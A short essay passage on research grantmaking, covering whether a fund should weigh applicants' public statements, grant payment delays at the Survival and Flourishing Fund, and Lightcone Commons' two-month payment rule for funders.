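People will disagree about whether the fund should judge applicants by their public statements. Donors are entitled to decide whom they support, and a grant can look like an endorsement. But researchers may avoid controversial statements if they think they could lose their income, and evaluators have less reason to spend time on a recommendation that someone else can set aside. The fund would have avoided some confusion by publishing its standards, and saying who applies them, before the evaluators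 began work.

A researcher whose grant has been recommended may still wait months for the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to pay the main round's grants between the September announcement and the end of the year, so anyone who resigned from a job on 30 September could have spent three months without a salary or a grant. On Lightcone Commons, funders commit to paying within two months of locking in their choices. If a funder doesn't pay, Habryka bars it from future rounds and tries to find a replacement, but he doesn't promise to cover the missing grant himself.
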